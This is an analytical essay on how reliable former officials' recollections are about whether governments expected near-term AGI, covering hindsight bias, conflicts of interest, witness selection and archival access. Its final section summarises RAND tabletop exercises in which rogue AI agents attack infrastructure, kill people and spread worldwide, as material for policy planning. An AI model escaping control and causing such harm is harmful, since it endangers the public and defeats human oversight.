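Hindsight can also change what skeptics remember. Suppose an official told his minister in 2023 that there was a 5 percent chance of AGI by 2030. In late 2026, impressed by recent models, he recalls having privately thought it was more like 25 percent, and he may sincerely believe that he always suspected the enthusiasts were right. If AGI arrives by 2030, his memory will have shifted toward the outcome by 20 points out of a possible 95, or 0.21.

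But he may really have had doubts that he kept to himself. Officials often sound more certain in meetings than they feel, and in 2023 a civil servant who talked about superintelligence risked looking foolish. If he believed 15 percent and said 5, his memory has moved only 10 of a possible 85 points, a shift of 0.12, and the rest of the difference comes from what he chose to say at the time. Buchanan, too, may have had a definite opinion about AGI that he didn't share at CSIS. Private notes or messages from the time would be the best way to tell a false memory from an unspoken belief.

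Skeptics who published their views are the easiest to check. Horowitz argued in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2025 that superintelligence was unlikely to arrive soon, and gave his reasons. If he ever says that he seriously doubted this at the time, readers can compare that account with the article. The unnamed officials who, according to Ball, thought AI was hype are harder to check. They could all remember having privately taken near-term AGI seriously, and nobody outside the government could show otherwise.

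If AGI doesn't arrive by 2029, the believers could have the opposite problem and remember having been more doubtful than they were. The Nixon study suggests that this effect would be weaker, since only 57 percent of students, barely more than chance, lowered their remembered probabilities for events they thought had not happened. Fischhoff and Beyth found that the effect was, if anything, smaller after several months, so the CIA chapter is wrong to say that it also grew with time.

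They suggested that people may pay less attention when something fails to happen. This could easily be true of AGI, since there may be no obvious moment when everyone would notice it was late. Buchanan's forecast at least has a deadline, and he made it in a recorded interview.

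## Self-justification and the interests of the witnesses

Self-justification biases each person's account toward whatever makes that person look better, so it can shift two colleagues' memories in opposite directions, whereas hindsight bias shifts everyone's memory toward what actually happened.

Suppose two officials both thought in 2022 that AGI had a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2028, and it does arrive. One had fought for a program to prepare for it, and the other had blocked the program. Hindsight alone would lead both to remember a number above 20. Self-justification might lead the supporter to remember 60 percent and the blocker 5, because "nobody could have known" is the blocker's best defense. If AGI doesn't arrive, the blocker will remember having been a firm skeptic, and the supporter will say the program was only ever a precaution. Neither has to lie, because people can sincerely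 misremember in their own favor.

### What the witnesses had to defend

The Biden witnesses' largest stake is in the chip export controls, which they designed and which companies and the next administration attacked. Jake Sullivan told The Verge that Nvidia had complained in 2022 that the controls would cost it a lot of money. He said the company was worth less than $400 billion then and several trillion three years later. These figures are a good answer to the claim that the controls would ruin Nvidia, but they are irrelevant to what officials expected of AI.

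Officials defending the controls may feel pressure to say they believed in AGI or to deny it, depending on the audience. People who expect AGI soon will find the policy farsighted if its designers expected it too, while skeptics will see a policy based on a disputed forecast as a gamble. Ben Buchanan and Chris McGuire say that the controls never depended on AGI. They may be right, but that is also the argument that protects the policy from the most critics.

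Officials also have to explain why they didn't do more. Buchanan said on The Ezra Klein Show that the administration was preparing for something "not going to arrive during our time in office". This position is convenient because it gives him credit for foresight and an excuse for the lack of a plan. But an official who cared only about his reputation would have been safer saying that nobody could have known. Buchanan invited Klein's hardest questions by forecasting something close to AGI within four years, which is some reason to think he believed the forecast.

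Former officials who want to criticize their successors can also have an incentive to stress how powerful AI may become. Sullivan told The Verge that letting China buy Nvidia's H200 chip was "just a gift to China", and that history would judge the Trump administration wrong for largely abandoning work on AI safety. Both decisions look worse the more powerful AI becomes. Buchanan complained to ChinaTalk that Trump had cut important power projects because they were solar, but that criticism doesn't depend on how far AI progresses.

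The successors have the opposite incentive. On March 1, 2026, David Sacks wrote on X that Biden's AI staff had gone to work at Anthropic as soon as the administration ended, according to MRC Free Speech America. The government was then in a dispute with Anthropic, so the charge was useful to him. It was true of some of the best-known witnesses, but Pirate Wires found that most of the leading figures had gone to universities and think tanks.

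### Jobs after government, and which came first

A witness's current employer can affect what they emphasize, but labs also hire people who already agree with them, so the order of events matters. The table gives the earliest dated evidence of each connection, which may have begun earlier.

| Person | Left office | Later connection | Earliest date | Main account given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Buchanan | January 2025 | Adviser to Anthropic and other AI and cybersecurity companies | May 30, 2025 | Before (Klein) and after (ChinaTalk) |
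| Tarun Chhabra | January 2025 | Head of national security policy, Anthropic | May 30, 2025 | After |
| David Cohen | January 2025 | Anthropic's national security advisory council | August 27, 2025 | None |
| Dean Ball | August 2025 | Head of Strategic Futures, OpenAI | June 2026 (announced) | Mostly before |
| Rishi Sunak | July 2024 | Senior adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft | October 2025 | After |

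In March 2025, The Ezra Klein Show introduced Buchanan as "not connected to an A.I. lab". Eighty-seven days later, Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* that he was an adviser to Anthropic and had been working for it on safety and other issues. The article doesn't give a start date. The introduction may have been accurate in March, but a person can have a future client in mind before signing anything. Listeners who return to the interview should know how soon the work followed.

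Albergotti also reported, citing an unnamed source, that Buchanan opposed the Trump administration's agreement to let Gulf states import large numbers of advanced AI chips. The agreement replaced a rule he had helped to design. He was therefore defending his own policy and criticizing his successors while advising a company at odds with the White House. All three interests gave him reason to oppose the agreement, so readers can't tell from his opposition which of them mattered, or whether he simply thought the agreement was a mistake.

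Buchanan disclosed the advisory work in the ChinaTalk interview, just after citing an Anthropic paper on hacking. He later named David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, as one of the intelligence leaders who understood AI. He didn't mention that Cohen had joined the advisory council Anthropic (2025) announced that August. Cohen may well deserve the praise, but Buchanan advised the same company.

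Buchanan's view on computing power clearly came before the job, since he published it in the summer of 2020, before Anthropic existed. His critics point to an earlier connection. According to the Washington Examiner, he came to the White House from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which received $97 million between 2019 and 2021 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary while he was in government, and the government reimbursed the university. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz argued that arrangements like this let AI companies influence policy from the inside.

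The dates don't fit the simplest version of that charge, because Buchanan had called for attention to chips before Moskovitz had a stake in Anthropic to protect. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The newspaper also noted that donors often support people who already share their views. That would explain the match without improper influence, but a rich donor's favorite ideas would still have had more advocates in government than otherwise.

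The order is harder to establish for his AGI forecast. He declined to discuss AGI in December 2024, made the forecast in the Klein interview in March 2025, and was advising Anthropic by the end of May. When he gave the interview, he no longer had to follow the White House's position and, as far as anyone has shown, no lab was paying him yet. The interview is therefore better evidence of his own opinion than anything he has said since.

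Chhabra gave his best-known account after joining Anthropic. Albergotti listed him among the company's hires just over four months after Biden left office, and Chhabra spoke to ChinaTalk that September. He already supported export controls before taking the job, having led that policy at the NSC. He had also been a senior fellow at CSET, according to his biography for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. But he is not known to have forecast transformative AI within three years while he was in government. He made that forecast in an answer about Anthropic's position, using the word "we", so it is reasonable to treat it as the company's. He later told ChinaTalk that he was "a little biased probably right now" about the importance of frontier AI.

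Ball described his colleagues' divided views in August 2025, ten months before Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* reported his move. He said he chose OpenAI because many breakthroughs on the path to transformative AI had happened there. The Revolving Door Project's *Dean Ball*, a hostile profile, notes that he and the company both support a federal law overriding state AI laws, and that both opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Ball opposed the bill before he joined the White House or OpenAI, so he seems to have formed his opinions before the company hired him. His more recent remarks about the Action Plan's hidden purpose deserve more caution, because he made them as he was joining a lab that expects to build AGI.

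In Britain, Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025 and said he would give the pay to a numeracy charity he and his wife had founded. He was thus advising two companies with a stake in AI when he said in 2026 that he wished he had done more on the subject as prime minister. But he had set up the taskforce and held the summit in 2023, long before he had either role. Matt Clifford was a technology investor before, during and after his work on the summit, so no change of employer could explain a change in his views. He also gave MPs his main explanation for the summit while he was still in the post.

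### Is near-term AGI an excuse?

The AI Now Institute makes a broader criticism that applies even to officials whom no company pays. It argues that the promise of AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing AI harms people. In its view, AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", because it is so vague and would be so powerful that it takes priority over everything else. Its example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed the climate effects of data centers by arguing that AI is more likely than people to solve climate change. AI companies benefit because investors keep paying for computing power as long as AGI seems close.

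The argument, applied to the former officials, is that a belief in near-term AGI makes a thin record look like wise restraint. An official who did little about biased hiring software or chatbots that harm children can say he was preparing for something much bigger.

Buchanan's interview with ChinaTalk gives this some support. When Jordan Schneider asked him about AI companions, he said it was morally simple that AI systems shouldn't help teenagers commit suicide, but that the administration "didn't really go near any of that" and had concentrated on national security. However, he questioned whether the federal government was the right body to regulate such things, rather than saying that AGI was more urgent. People made that argument about the limits of government long before AI.

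The criticism is much weaker as a description of the whole administration. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and much of Arati Prabhakar's work dealt with AI that people were already using. Belief in AGI was the excuse only if officials who held it dropped or blocked work on present harms because of it, and none of the accounts describes that. Congress's failure to pass AI laws is a simpler explanation for much of what the government left undone.

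Saying that they expected AGI soon is also a poor excuse for officials, because it leads people to judge them by a higher standard. Buchanan found this when Klein asked him why officials had no plan for mass job losses. An official who wanted to avoid blame would do better to say that the technology was uncertain and progress might soon stop.

AI Now supported its doubts about AGI with an early 2025 survey in which 76 percent of AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce it. AI has improved a great deal since then, but the complaint about present harms doesn't depend on the survey, because governments could neglect those harms just as badly if AGI were close.

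### Admissions that cost something

A statement against interest is an admission that harms the speaker's own interests. Courts and historians give such statements extra weight because people seldom invent facts that embarrass them. But many apparent admissions do the speaker little harm. A speaker may confess to a fault the audience admires, confess to something everyone already knows, or put most of the blame on someone else.

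Buchanan's best-known regret about the chip controls posed little risk to his reputation. He told ChinaTalk that he "would have loved to do even more, even faster", then added that this "was my disposition throughout this process". This implies that he had been right all along and the system had been too slow. His listeners mostly favor strict controls, and so does Anthropic, so the regret made him look better to both. A riskier regret would have been that he had argued against an important restriction in 2022 and turned out to be wrong.

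He came closer to a real admission when he said that the 2022 controls had used the wrong measure of chip performance, a technical mistake in the area where he claimed expertise. But the administration had already changed the measure in 2023, so the mistake was already on the public record.

Sullivan's admission of a "failure of imagination" is partly against his own interest, because it was his job to imagine what could go wrong, and his planners missed a policy change that came within a year of his departure. But he was referring to his failure to imagine that Trump would reverse the controls. He also told The Verge that the reversal had stunned many of Trump's own supporters in Congress, which makes the mistake look forgivable and Trump look reckless. He was not admitting that he had underestimated AGI, although readers who saw only the phrase could easily think so.

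Speaking about 2022, Chhabra admitted that nuclear modeling was more an easy argument than a strong one. The admission is awkward for a policy he led, because it helps critics who say the official justification was a pretext. In the same answer he said that the development of language models had been "a big focus", which makes him look farsighted and suits his employer. We can therefore be more confident that the nuclear argument was secondary than that language models were as central as he remembers.

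Praise for a political opponent can also be useful evidence. Sullivan told The Verge that the Trump administration had given AI a great deal of high-level attention: "I'm glad to see them elevating and prioritizing the issue." He was furious with the administration about chips, so he had little reason to flatter it. His praise supports Ball's account that officials were paying much more attention to AI by the summer of 2025. Chhabra also gave the administration "real credit" for getting agencies to use AI, but this is weaker evidence because Anthropic had a contract with the Defense Department and so was praising a customer.

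| Statement | Cost to the speaker | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Buchanan: wanted to do more on chips, and faster | Almost none | His superiors were more cautious than he was |
| Buchanan: the 2022 chip measure was wrong and memory controls came late | Some, but already public | The team was still learning about the technology |
| Buchanan: work on job losses was mostly "an intellectual exercise" | High; Klein called the lack of a brief "slightly damning" | There was no plan for mass unemployment |
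| Buchanan and Sullivan: White House staff couldn't use modern AI at work | Moderate, shared with the bureaucracy | Adopting AI was not an urgent priority |
| Sullivan: planners assumed the chip controls would last | Moderate, but it also blames Trump | The planning exercise had a serious gap |
| Chhabra: nuclear modeling was the easy argument, not the main concern | High for the policy's reputation | Expectations about AI helped to produce the controls |
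| McGuire: thought continued scaling likely but not guaranteed | Some; he gives up credit for foresight | Belief varied within the chip team |
| Sunak: wishes he had done more on AI | Low, and consistent with his present work | AI was not among his top priorities |

The most damaging admissions are mostly about things officials didn't do. None is that the government expected AGI, which some audiences would take as a boast and others as an embarrassment.

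### John Dean and the White House tapes

Historians can rarely compare an official's memory of a private conversation with a recording, but they can for John Dean, President Nixon's White House counsel. Dean described dozens of meetings to the Senate's Watergate committee in June 1973. His opening statement ran to 245 pages, and some writers called him "the human tape recorder". The committee then learned that Nixon had secretly recorded everything said in the Oval Office.

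In *John Dean's Memory*, Neisser (1981) compared the transcripts of two conversations with Dean's testimony about them. One took place on September 15, 1972, the day a grand jury indicted only seven men over the Watergate burglary. Dean testified that Nixon began by asking him to sit down, said Robert Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, had kept him informed, and told Dean he had done a good job. Dean also said he had warned that the affair might one day unravel.

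According to Neisser, "hardly a word of Dean's account is true." Nixon said none of the things Dean attributed to him at the start of the meeting. He did compliment Dean later on, for "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean forgot that phrase. Dean had also given no warning, and had instead told the president that by election day "nothing is going to come crashing down to our surprise". Neisser thought Dean was remembering the meeting as it should have gone, with praise for himself at the beginning and good advice at the end.

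Dean did much better on the meeting of March 21, 1973, when he told Nixon there was a cancer close to the presidency. He had prepared what amounted to an hour-long report, and he remembered it well. But he almost entirely forgot the second part of the meeting, after Haldeman came in and Dean was no longer the center of attention. Nixon also said repeatedly at the meeting that he could find a million dollars to pay the burglars. Dean remembered this vividly, down to the way the president rolled back his chair, but dated it eight days too early.

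Dean was nevertheless right about the most important facts: there was a cover-up, Nixon knew about it, and the people Dean named took part. Neisser thought this was because Dean had combined many similar conversations into a few memorable scenes. He called such memories "repisodic", because what feels like one episode represents repeated events. He cautioned that he had studied only two conversations, and guessed that Dean's ambition made him distort more than most people would.

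Cross-examination didn't expose the errors. Senator Howard Baker pressed Dean to say whether he was giving Nixon's exact words. Dean hedged several times, then agreed that one invented compliment was "close to the exact language". Neisser thought the questioning may have made Dean more credible overall. An interviewer who presses a former official for more detail about a meeting on AGI could likewise make the official seem more credible without exposing errors in the account.

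Buchanan's story about the colleague who contrasted his theory with the government's practice resembles the scenes Dean remembered. It is short and vivid, and Buchanan is the one who turned out to be right. Someone may have said exactly that, but the story is better evidence that officials often resisted the chip team's arguments than that this exchange happened as he tells it. The arguments he has repeated for years, such as the comparison with the railroads, are more like Dean's prepared report, and he probably remembers them accurately.

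Dean's imaginary warning matters even more here, because if AI causes a disaster, some former officials will remember warning a president or prime minister about AGI, whether or not they did. They should be able to point to a memo, a slide or a colleague who was in the room.

### Richard Clarke and al-Qaeda

Richard Clarke's case is closer to the AGI accounts, because the dispute was about how seriously a government had taken a threat. Clarke coordinated counterterrorism in the Clinton and George W. Bush White Houses. In March 2004, with a new book on sale, he told the 9/11 Commission that the Bush administration had not treated terrorism as urgent. The next day, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, used his testimony to criticize Bush. Mitch McConnell, a Republican senator, said Clarke had a grudge and "lacks credibility".

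Clarke did have a motive. According to the 9/11 Commission, the new national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, kept him in his job but ended his de facto membership of the Principals Committee, a group of cabinet-level officials. He saw this as a demotion. In May or June 2001 he asked to move to cybersecurity, and he later told the Commission that the administration was not "serious about al Qaeda". Rice said he had never expressed that frustration to her.

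The documents confirmed Clarke's main facts. On January 25, 2001, five days after Bush took office, he wrote to Rice that "we urgently need" a principals' review of al-Qaeda. The principals didn't meet about it until September 4, although they met often about Russia, the Persian Gulf and the Middle East. Rice wrote in 2004 that "No al Qaeda plan was turned over to the new administration." But Elias (2005) points out in *Bush Administration's First Memo on al-Qaeda Declassified* that Clarke's memo came with a strategy paper from December 2000 and an earlier plan from 1998. Clarke acknowledged that people disagreed about whether to call the material a plan, a strategy or a set of options.

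Clarke's broader judgment was too harsh. The Commission found that the administration had proposed a 27 percent increase in the CIA's counterterrorism funding, and that by June officials had drafted a directive aimed at eliminating al-Qaeda as a threat. A CIA official who wanted faster action still said that Rice "got it". Clarke thought the draft was essentially his own proposal from the previous December. If so, the administration was adopting his policy, but very slowly.

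Clarke also made one admission that did go against his interests. Slade Gorton, a Republican commissioner, asked whether there was the remotest chance that adopting all his January recommendations immediately would have prevented the attacks. Clarke replied, "No." He could have left open the possibility that Bush would have saved thousands of lives by listening to him.

Clarke's critics had found a statement he made in office that seemed to contradict him. In August 2002, while he still worked for Bush, he told reporters that the administration had decided early on to pursue the existing policy against al-Qaeda vigorously. Clarke explained that the White House had asked him to stress the positive. Statements made in office are useful because hindsight and a later job can't have affected them, but the speaker's employer at the time could have. Buchanan's refusal in December 2024 to discuss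 AGI may have had a similar cause.

Other officials also remembered events in ways that suited them. Bill Clinton recalled telling Bush in December 2000 that bin Laden and al-Qaeda would be by far his biggest threat. Bush did not remember Clinton saying much about al-Qaeda, and recalled more about North Korea and the Israeli-Palestinian peace process. Rice and her predecessor, Sandy Berger, disagreed similarly about their conversation. Without a recording, the Commission could only report both versions.

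The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004) relied more on conduct than on these memories to judge how seriously the government had taken the threat. Clinton, Bush and their advisers all said they had understood that bin Laden was dangerous, but the Commission concluded from "the character and pace of their policy efforts" that they had not fully understood how many people he might kill, or how soon. It noted that the effort to contain Serbia in the late 1990s had been orders of magnitude larger. This criticism covered both administrations, including the years when Clarke had more influence. Even he had imagined hundreds of deaths rather than thousands in his warning of September 4.

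The same method would work for AGI. Officials who say "we took it seriously" could be as sincere as the two presidents who said they understood al-Qaeda, and their statement could reveal as little about priority. Meeting calendars, budgets and the speed of decisions would show how much priority AGI got compared with the war in Ukraine or ordinary competition with China. A memo like Clarke's would also help, because it would show what a worried official asked for and how long a reply took.

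The Commission also criticized the absence of a new national intelligence estimate on terrorism between 1997 and the attacks. Such an estimate might have forced officials who saw al-Qaeda as a nuisance to argue openly with those who saw it as a major threat. The Biden administration included both people convinced that AI would soon become very powerful and at least one senior Pentagon official who probably doubted that AGI would arrive as a single event. None of the witnesses has described an estimate that made the two sides settle the question, though a classified one may exist.

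## Unrepresentative access: who speaks, and what outsiders can check

Ben Buchanan estimated that the government hired more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to build its AI capacity. Most of what the public knows about American officials' views on AGI comes from about ten former officials. Even if they were all honest and remembered perfectly, they could leave a false impression, because they are not a random sample of the people who worked on AI.

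### How an official becomes a witness

The public hears from a former official only if that person got a job working on AI, received briefings from the labs, left government free to talk, wanted to talk, and was invited by a host. People who expect AGI soon seem more likely than others to pass each step.

Before joining the Biden White House, Jason Matheny researched threats to human survival at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and founded CSET, the Georgetown think tank. According to the Washington Examiner, he hired Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the government borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, citing WIRED, attributes the main work on the chip controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and OSTP, and names Matheny, Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra.

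Less senior staff often came through similar channels. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022. Horizon paid the salaries of AI fellows in Congress and at the Defense, State and Homeland Security Departments. It said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks from AI. But an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the program would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said it valued ideological diversity. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quoted a person close to Horizon who said the fellows held a wide range of views. Some fellows have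 published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

Buchanan, Chhabra and Jake Sullivan were in office before Horizon existed, so the program can't explain their beliefs. The shortage of experts may explain more than the donors do. Few policy specialists understood large AI models in 2021, and many of those who did had taken up the subject because they thought it would become extremely important. A White House hiring only for competence would therefore have hired a disproportionate number of believers.

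The officials who spent the most time with AI labs were probably those who found them credible, because officials who doubted the labs had less reason to accept another meeting. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch."

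The timing of departures can affect which former officials' views outsiders hear, as it did in the second Trump White House. Dean Ball, who expected AI to be transformative, left after four months and gave several long interviews. Sriram Krishnan, who called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", stayed for most of another year. Until Krishnan left, outsiders could get a former insider's account from Ball but not from him.

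Former officials who expected AGI have a better story to tell. They can describe an early conviction, a struggle with the bureaucracy and later events that seemed to prove them right. An official who spent three years buying software for the Treasury and never heard anyone mention AGI has useful evidence too, but not enough material for a long interview.

Hosts tend to invite people they know. Buchanan said on the ChinaTalk podcast that most of the small group that arrived at the White House in 2021 had already been guests on the show. The host, Jordan Schneider, had been sending him books about the Second World War for years. When Buchanan said that understanding the technology was the best way to influence policy, Schneider replied that this was the answer "we want to hear on ChinaTalk". Buchanan conceded that he might be "presenting too rosy a view" but said it matched his experience.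 At a December 2024 event, Greg Allen introduced Buchanan by recalling that both men had been "already on that train" when few others were interested in AI (CSIS, 2024).

Skeptics do get invited, as when ChinaTalk interviewed Michael Horowitz. But a host planning an episode on AGI would have little reason to call Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. He told Politico that the focus on catastrophic risk was "speculative science fiction". His view matters as much as Buchanan's in judging whether the White House as a whole expected AGI.

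Small advantages at each step can add up to a very large one. The figures in this table are invented, and start with 400 people who could have worked on AI for the government, of whom one in ten expected near-term AGI.

| Step | Expected near-term AGI | Did not expect it | Share who expected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could have worked on AI | 40 | 360 | 10% |
| Hired to work on AI | 20 | 90 | 18% |
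| Briefed by frontier labs | 16 | 45 | 26% |
| Left government free to talk | 12 | 27 | 31% |
| Wanted to talk | 8 | 9 | 47% |
| Invited by a host | 6 | 3 | 67% |

Believers are at most 2.25 times as likely as the others to continue at any step, yet they end up as two thirds of the speakers. The bias in hiring affects who works on AI in government, while the later steps affect only whom the public hears from. If believers were more likely to get AI jobs, the AI staff really were more likely than other officials to expect AGI.

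### A wider sample

Scholars who interview political elites have a similar problem, because they often find interviewees by asking each person to suggest others, a method called snowball sampling. This helps them reach people in a closed group, but it can leave out dissenting accounts, since people tend to recommend colleagues who share their view of events. A safer method is to list everyone who held a relevant post, approach them all and report how many refused.

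*Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis and Hsia, 2026) draws on interviews with 33 former Biden officials, far more than have discussed AGI on podcasts. Chivvis and Hsia tried to check the officials' opinions, and "perhaps self-aggrandizements", against reporting from the time, and to make clear which judgments were their own and which came from an official.

Their executive summary treats technology as the center of Biden's strategy toward China. It lists AI with semiconductors and advanced manufacturing but doesn't mention AGI. They were studying relations with China, so some of the 33 may have had strong views on AGI that the summary leaves out. But if the administration had generally assumed that AGI was a few years away, it would be strange to leave that out of a summary of how it planned to compete.

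### When five accounts count as one

Agreement among former officials is strong evidence only if they reached their conclusions separately. Buchanan said the 2020 paper on scaling laws and the release of GPT-3 were enough to convince him "and others heading to the Biden administration" of the importance of computing power. These officials had read the same research, and several had worked at the same think tank. Once in office, they talked to the same few labs and to one another.

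Transformer reports that three ideas became popular in US policy circles after ChatGPT came out: AGI would arrive soon, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage. The article says Eric Schmidt, CSET and RAND were among those who appear to have shaped the administration's thinking. It also discloses that Open Philanthropy, which funded both CSET and RAND, is Transformer's main funder.

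Ideas also moved between these groups. Dario Amodei's 2024 essay on the future of AI credited a RAND draft for the essay's strategy of keeping a coalition of democracies ahead. Matheny, by then running RAND, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that its analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming White House action, according to the Washington Examiner. An official who heard a lab and a think tank each make the case for near-term AGI may have heard the same argument from both.

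Shared sources weaken some claims more than others. If five officials expected AGI because they had all read the same paper, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the paper itself. But if all five remember attending a meeting to plan for AGI, each account is separate evidence that the meeting took place, wherever they got their forecasts, as long as they remember it independently. They may not, because former officials hear one another's interviews. Schneider, for example, told Buchanan what Sullivan had recently said on the same podcast.

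News coverage can also make one account look like several. TIME got its account of the 2022 Situation Room exercise from Sullivan, The Verge's reporter read about the exercise in TIME, and Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* reproduces The Verge's description.

A likelihood ratio shows how much an account should change our minds. It is the probability that someone would make a statement if the claim is true, divided by the probability that they would make it if the claim is false. The numbers below are illustrative.

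Suppose we start by thinking there is a 30 percent chance that a government planned for near-term AGI. If it did, a former official would say so 90 percent of the time. If it didn't, an official would still say so 60 percent of the time, because "planned" is a vague word and the claim is flattering. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5. To apply it, we turn the probability into odds, multiply, and turn the result back:

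- starting odds = 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43
- new odds = 0.43 × 1.5 = 0.64
- new probability = 0.64 ÷ (1 + 0.64) = 39 percent

If five officials say the same thing independently, we multiply by 1.5 five times, for a combined ratio of about 7.6, but we multiply only once if all five are repeating one source.

| Evidence | Combined ratio | Probability, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One account | 1.5 | 39% |
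| Five accounts that repeat one source | 1.5 | 39% |
| Five accounts from two independent sources | 2.25 | 49% |
| Five independent accounts | 7.6 | 76% |
| One costly admission that the government planned | 5 | 68% |
| One official who is asked and doesn't say it planned | 0.25 | 10% |

The last row shows why missing witnesses matter so much. An official would fail to confirm the planning 10 percent of the time if it happened and 40 percent of the time if it didn't, a ratio of 0.25. One such answer outweighs three independent confirmations, so the four answers together would lower the probability from 30 to 27 percent.

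How a witness was chosen also affects how much we can learn from their account. Suppose a host can call ten former officials and stops at the first one who says the government planned for AGI. On these figures, the host will almost certainly find one whether or not the claim is true, so listeners learn almost nothing from the interview about whether the government did plan for it. They would need to know how many officials the host called before finding that one.

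An admission that is five times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false is nearly as strong evidence for the claim as five independent accounts. The closest example is Sullivan's admission that his planners never considered a reversal of the chip controls. It is better evidence that officials worked through scenarios for an AI race than that those scenarios included AGI.

A more specific question can also help if the official answers with details that other people could contradict. Suppose the host asks for the date of a planning meeting and the names of others who attended. If officials could answer 80 percent of the time when the planning was real and only 20 percent of the time when it wasn't, the likelihood ratio would be 4, and one answer would raise the probability that the planning was real to 63 percent.

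### What secrecy hides

Former American officials must keep classified information secret for life. Those who had access to the most sensitive intelligence have usually also agreed to submit manuscripts for government review before publication. The reviewers are supposed to remove secrets, not criticism, but the process can delay a book for months and may discourage its author from covering certain subjects.

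A live interview has no manuscript to review, so former officials have to decide for themselves what to leave out. When the conversation turned to offensive hacking, Buchanan told ChinaTalk that there were "limits to what we can say in this setting." Listeners could hear that he was holding something back, but they can't tell when a speaker avoids a subject altogether.

Secrecy could be hiding a detailed plan for AGI, or an intelligence estimate that dismissed the idea. It also keeps some of the best-informed people from speaking on podcasts. Buchanan also named Charles Luftig, of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, among the intelligence leaders who he said understood AI. Luftig would know much more than Buchanan about what the agencies had concluded, but be less free to discuss it.

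### When the records open

The Presidential Records Act makes White House records the property of the United States. Before the act, they were the president's private property, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Presidential Records Act*. The National Archives took custody of Biden's records when he left office. The public can request them under the Freedom of Information Act from January 20, 2030, according to the Biden Library's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Archivists may open some earlier.

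That date is exactly a year after Trump's term is due to end. Historians will therefore already know whether Buchanan's forecast came true when they read his memos, and they too will have to guard against hindsight.

Outsiders who can request a record may still wait a long time for it. In September 2025 the National Archives (2025) notified the White House that it intended to open 144 emails and one audiovisual file from Biden's time as vice president, which had ended more than eight years earlier. Archivists had first checked them for six kinds of material that a president can restrict, including confidential advice. A memo urging Sullivan to prepare for AGI would probably count as confidential advice, which a president can restrict for up to 12 years after leaving office. Classified records also need a separate review.

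| Records | When the public can request them | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Federal departments and OSTP | Now | Exemptions for secrets and internal deliberations |
| First Trump White House | Since January 20, 2026 | Restrictions, classification and delays |
| Biden White House, including the NSC | January 20, 2030 | The same |
| Confidential advice to Biden, if restricted | As late as January 2037 | Classification and claims of privilege |
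| Second Trump White House | January 2034, if the term ends on schedule | The same, and doubts about preservation |

Researchers can get some records before 2030. The Washington Examiner used the Freedom of Information Act to get the records of Buchanan's hiring in 2026. Requests to the Commerce Department might turn up emails about the reasons for the chip controls. The first Trump administration's White House records opened to requests this January, according to the Trump Library's *Research Questions*, and could show whether anyone there was discussing AGI before Biden's staff arrived.

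The second Trump administration's records are less secure. On April 1, 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional, although earlier presidents had complied with it without serious objection, according to Just Security's *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional*. The White House then issued new guidance to staff. In May, Judge John Bates found that the guidance anticipated that staff would do some government business on personal devices but did not require them to preserve the messages. He ordered the White House to follow the law, but his order did not cover Trump or Vice President JD Vance personally, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026). In October, appeals court judges pressed the administration hard on its argument that presidents own their records (Hallas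 2026, *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records*).

If the administration wins, historians may never see some of the messages that officials exchanged in 2026, when the White House changed its AI policy. Private messages are often the best evidence of what people believed but wouldn't say in a meeting. Biden's records are less likely to disappear because the archives already have them, but public access to them depends on the same law.

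### What officials do in RAND's exercises

Exercises avoid the problem of memory, because researchers can write down what officials say as they respond to a crisis. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of simulations about advanced AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran from spring 2025. The players spent two hours acting as the NSC's Principals Committee. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second round, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

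In all four exercises, the players said that defeating the rogue AI would require international cooperation, including with China, and that a private channel to Beijing should already exist. Chris McGuire recalled that Biden's chip team had considered managing AI jointly with China and rejected the idea. Both reactions make sense in context, but the difference between them suggests that a former official's memory of ordinary policymaking may be a poor guide to what officials would do in an emergency.

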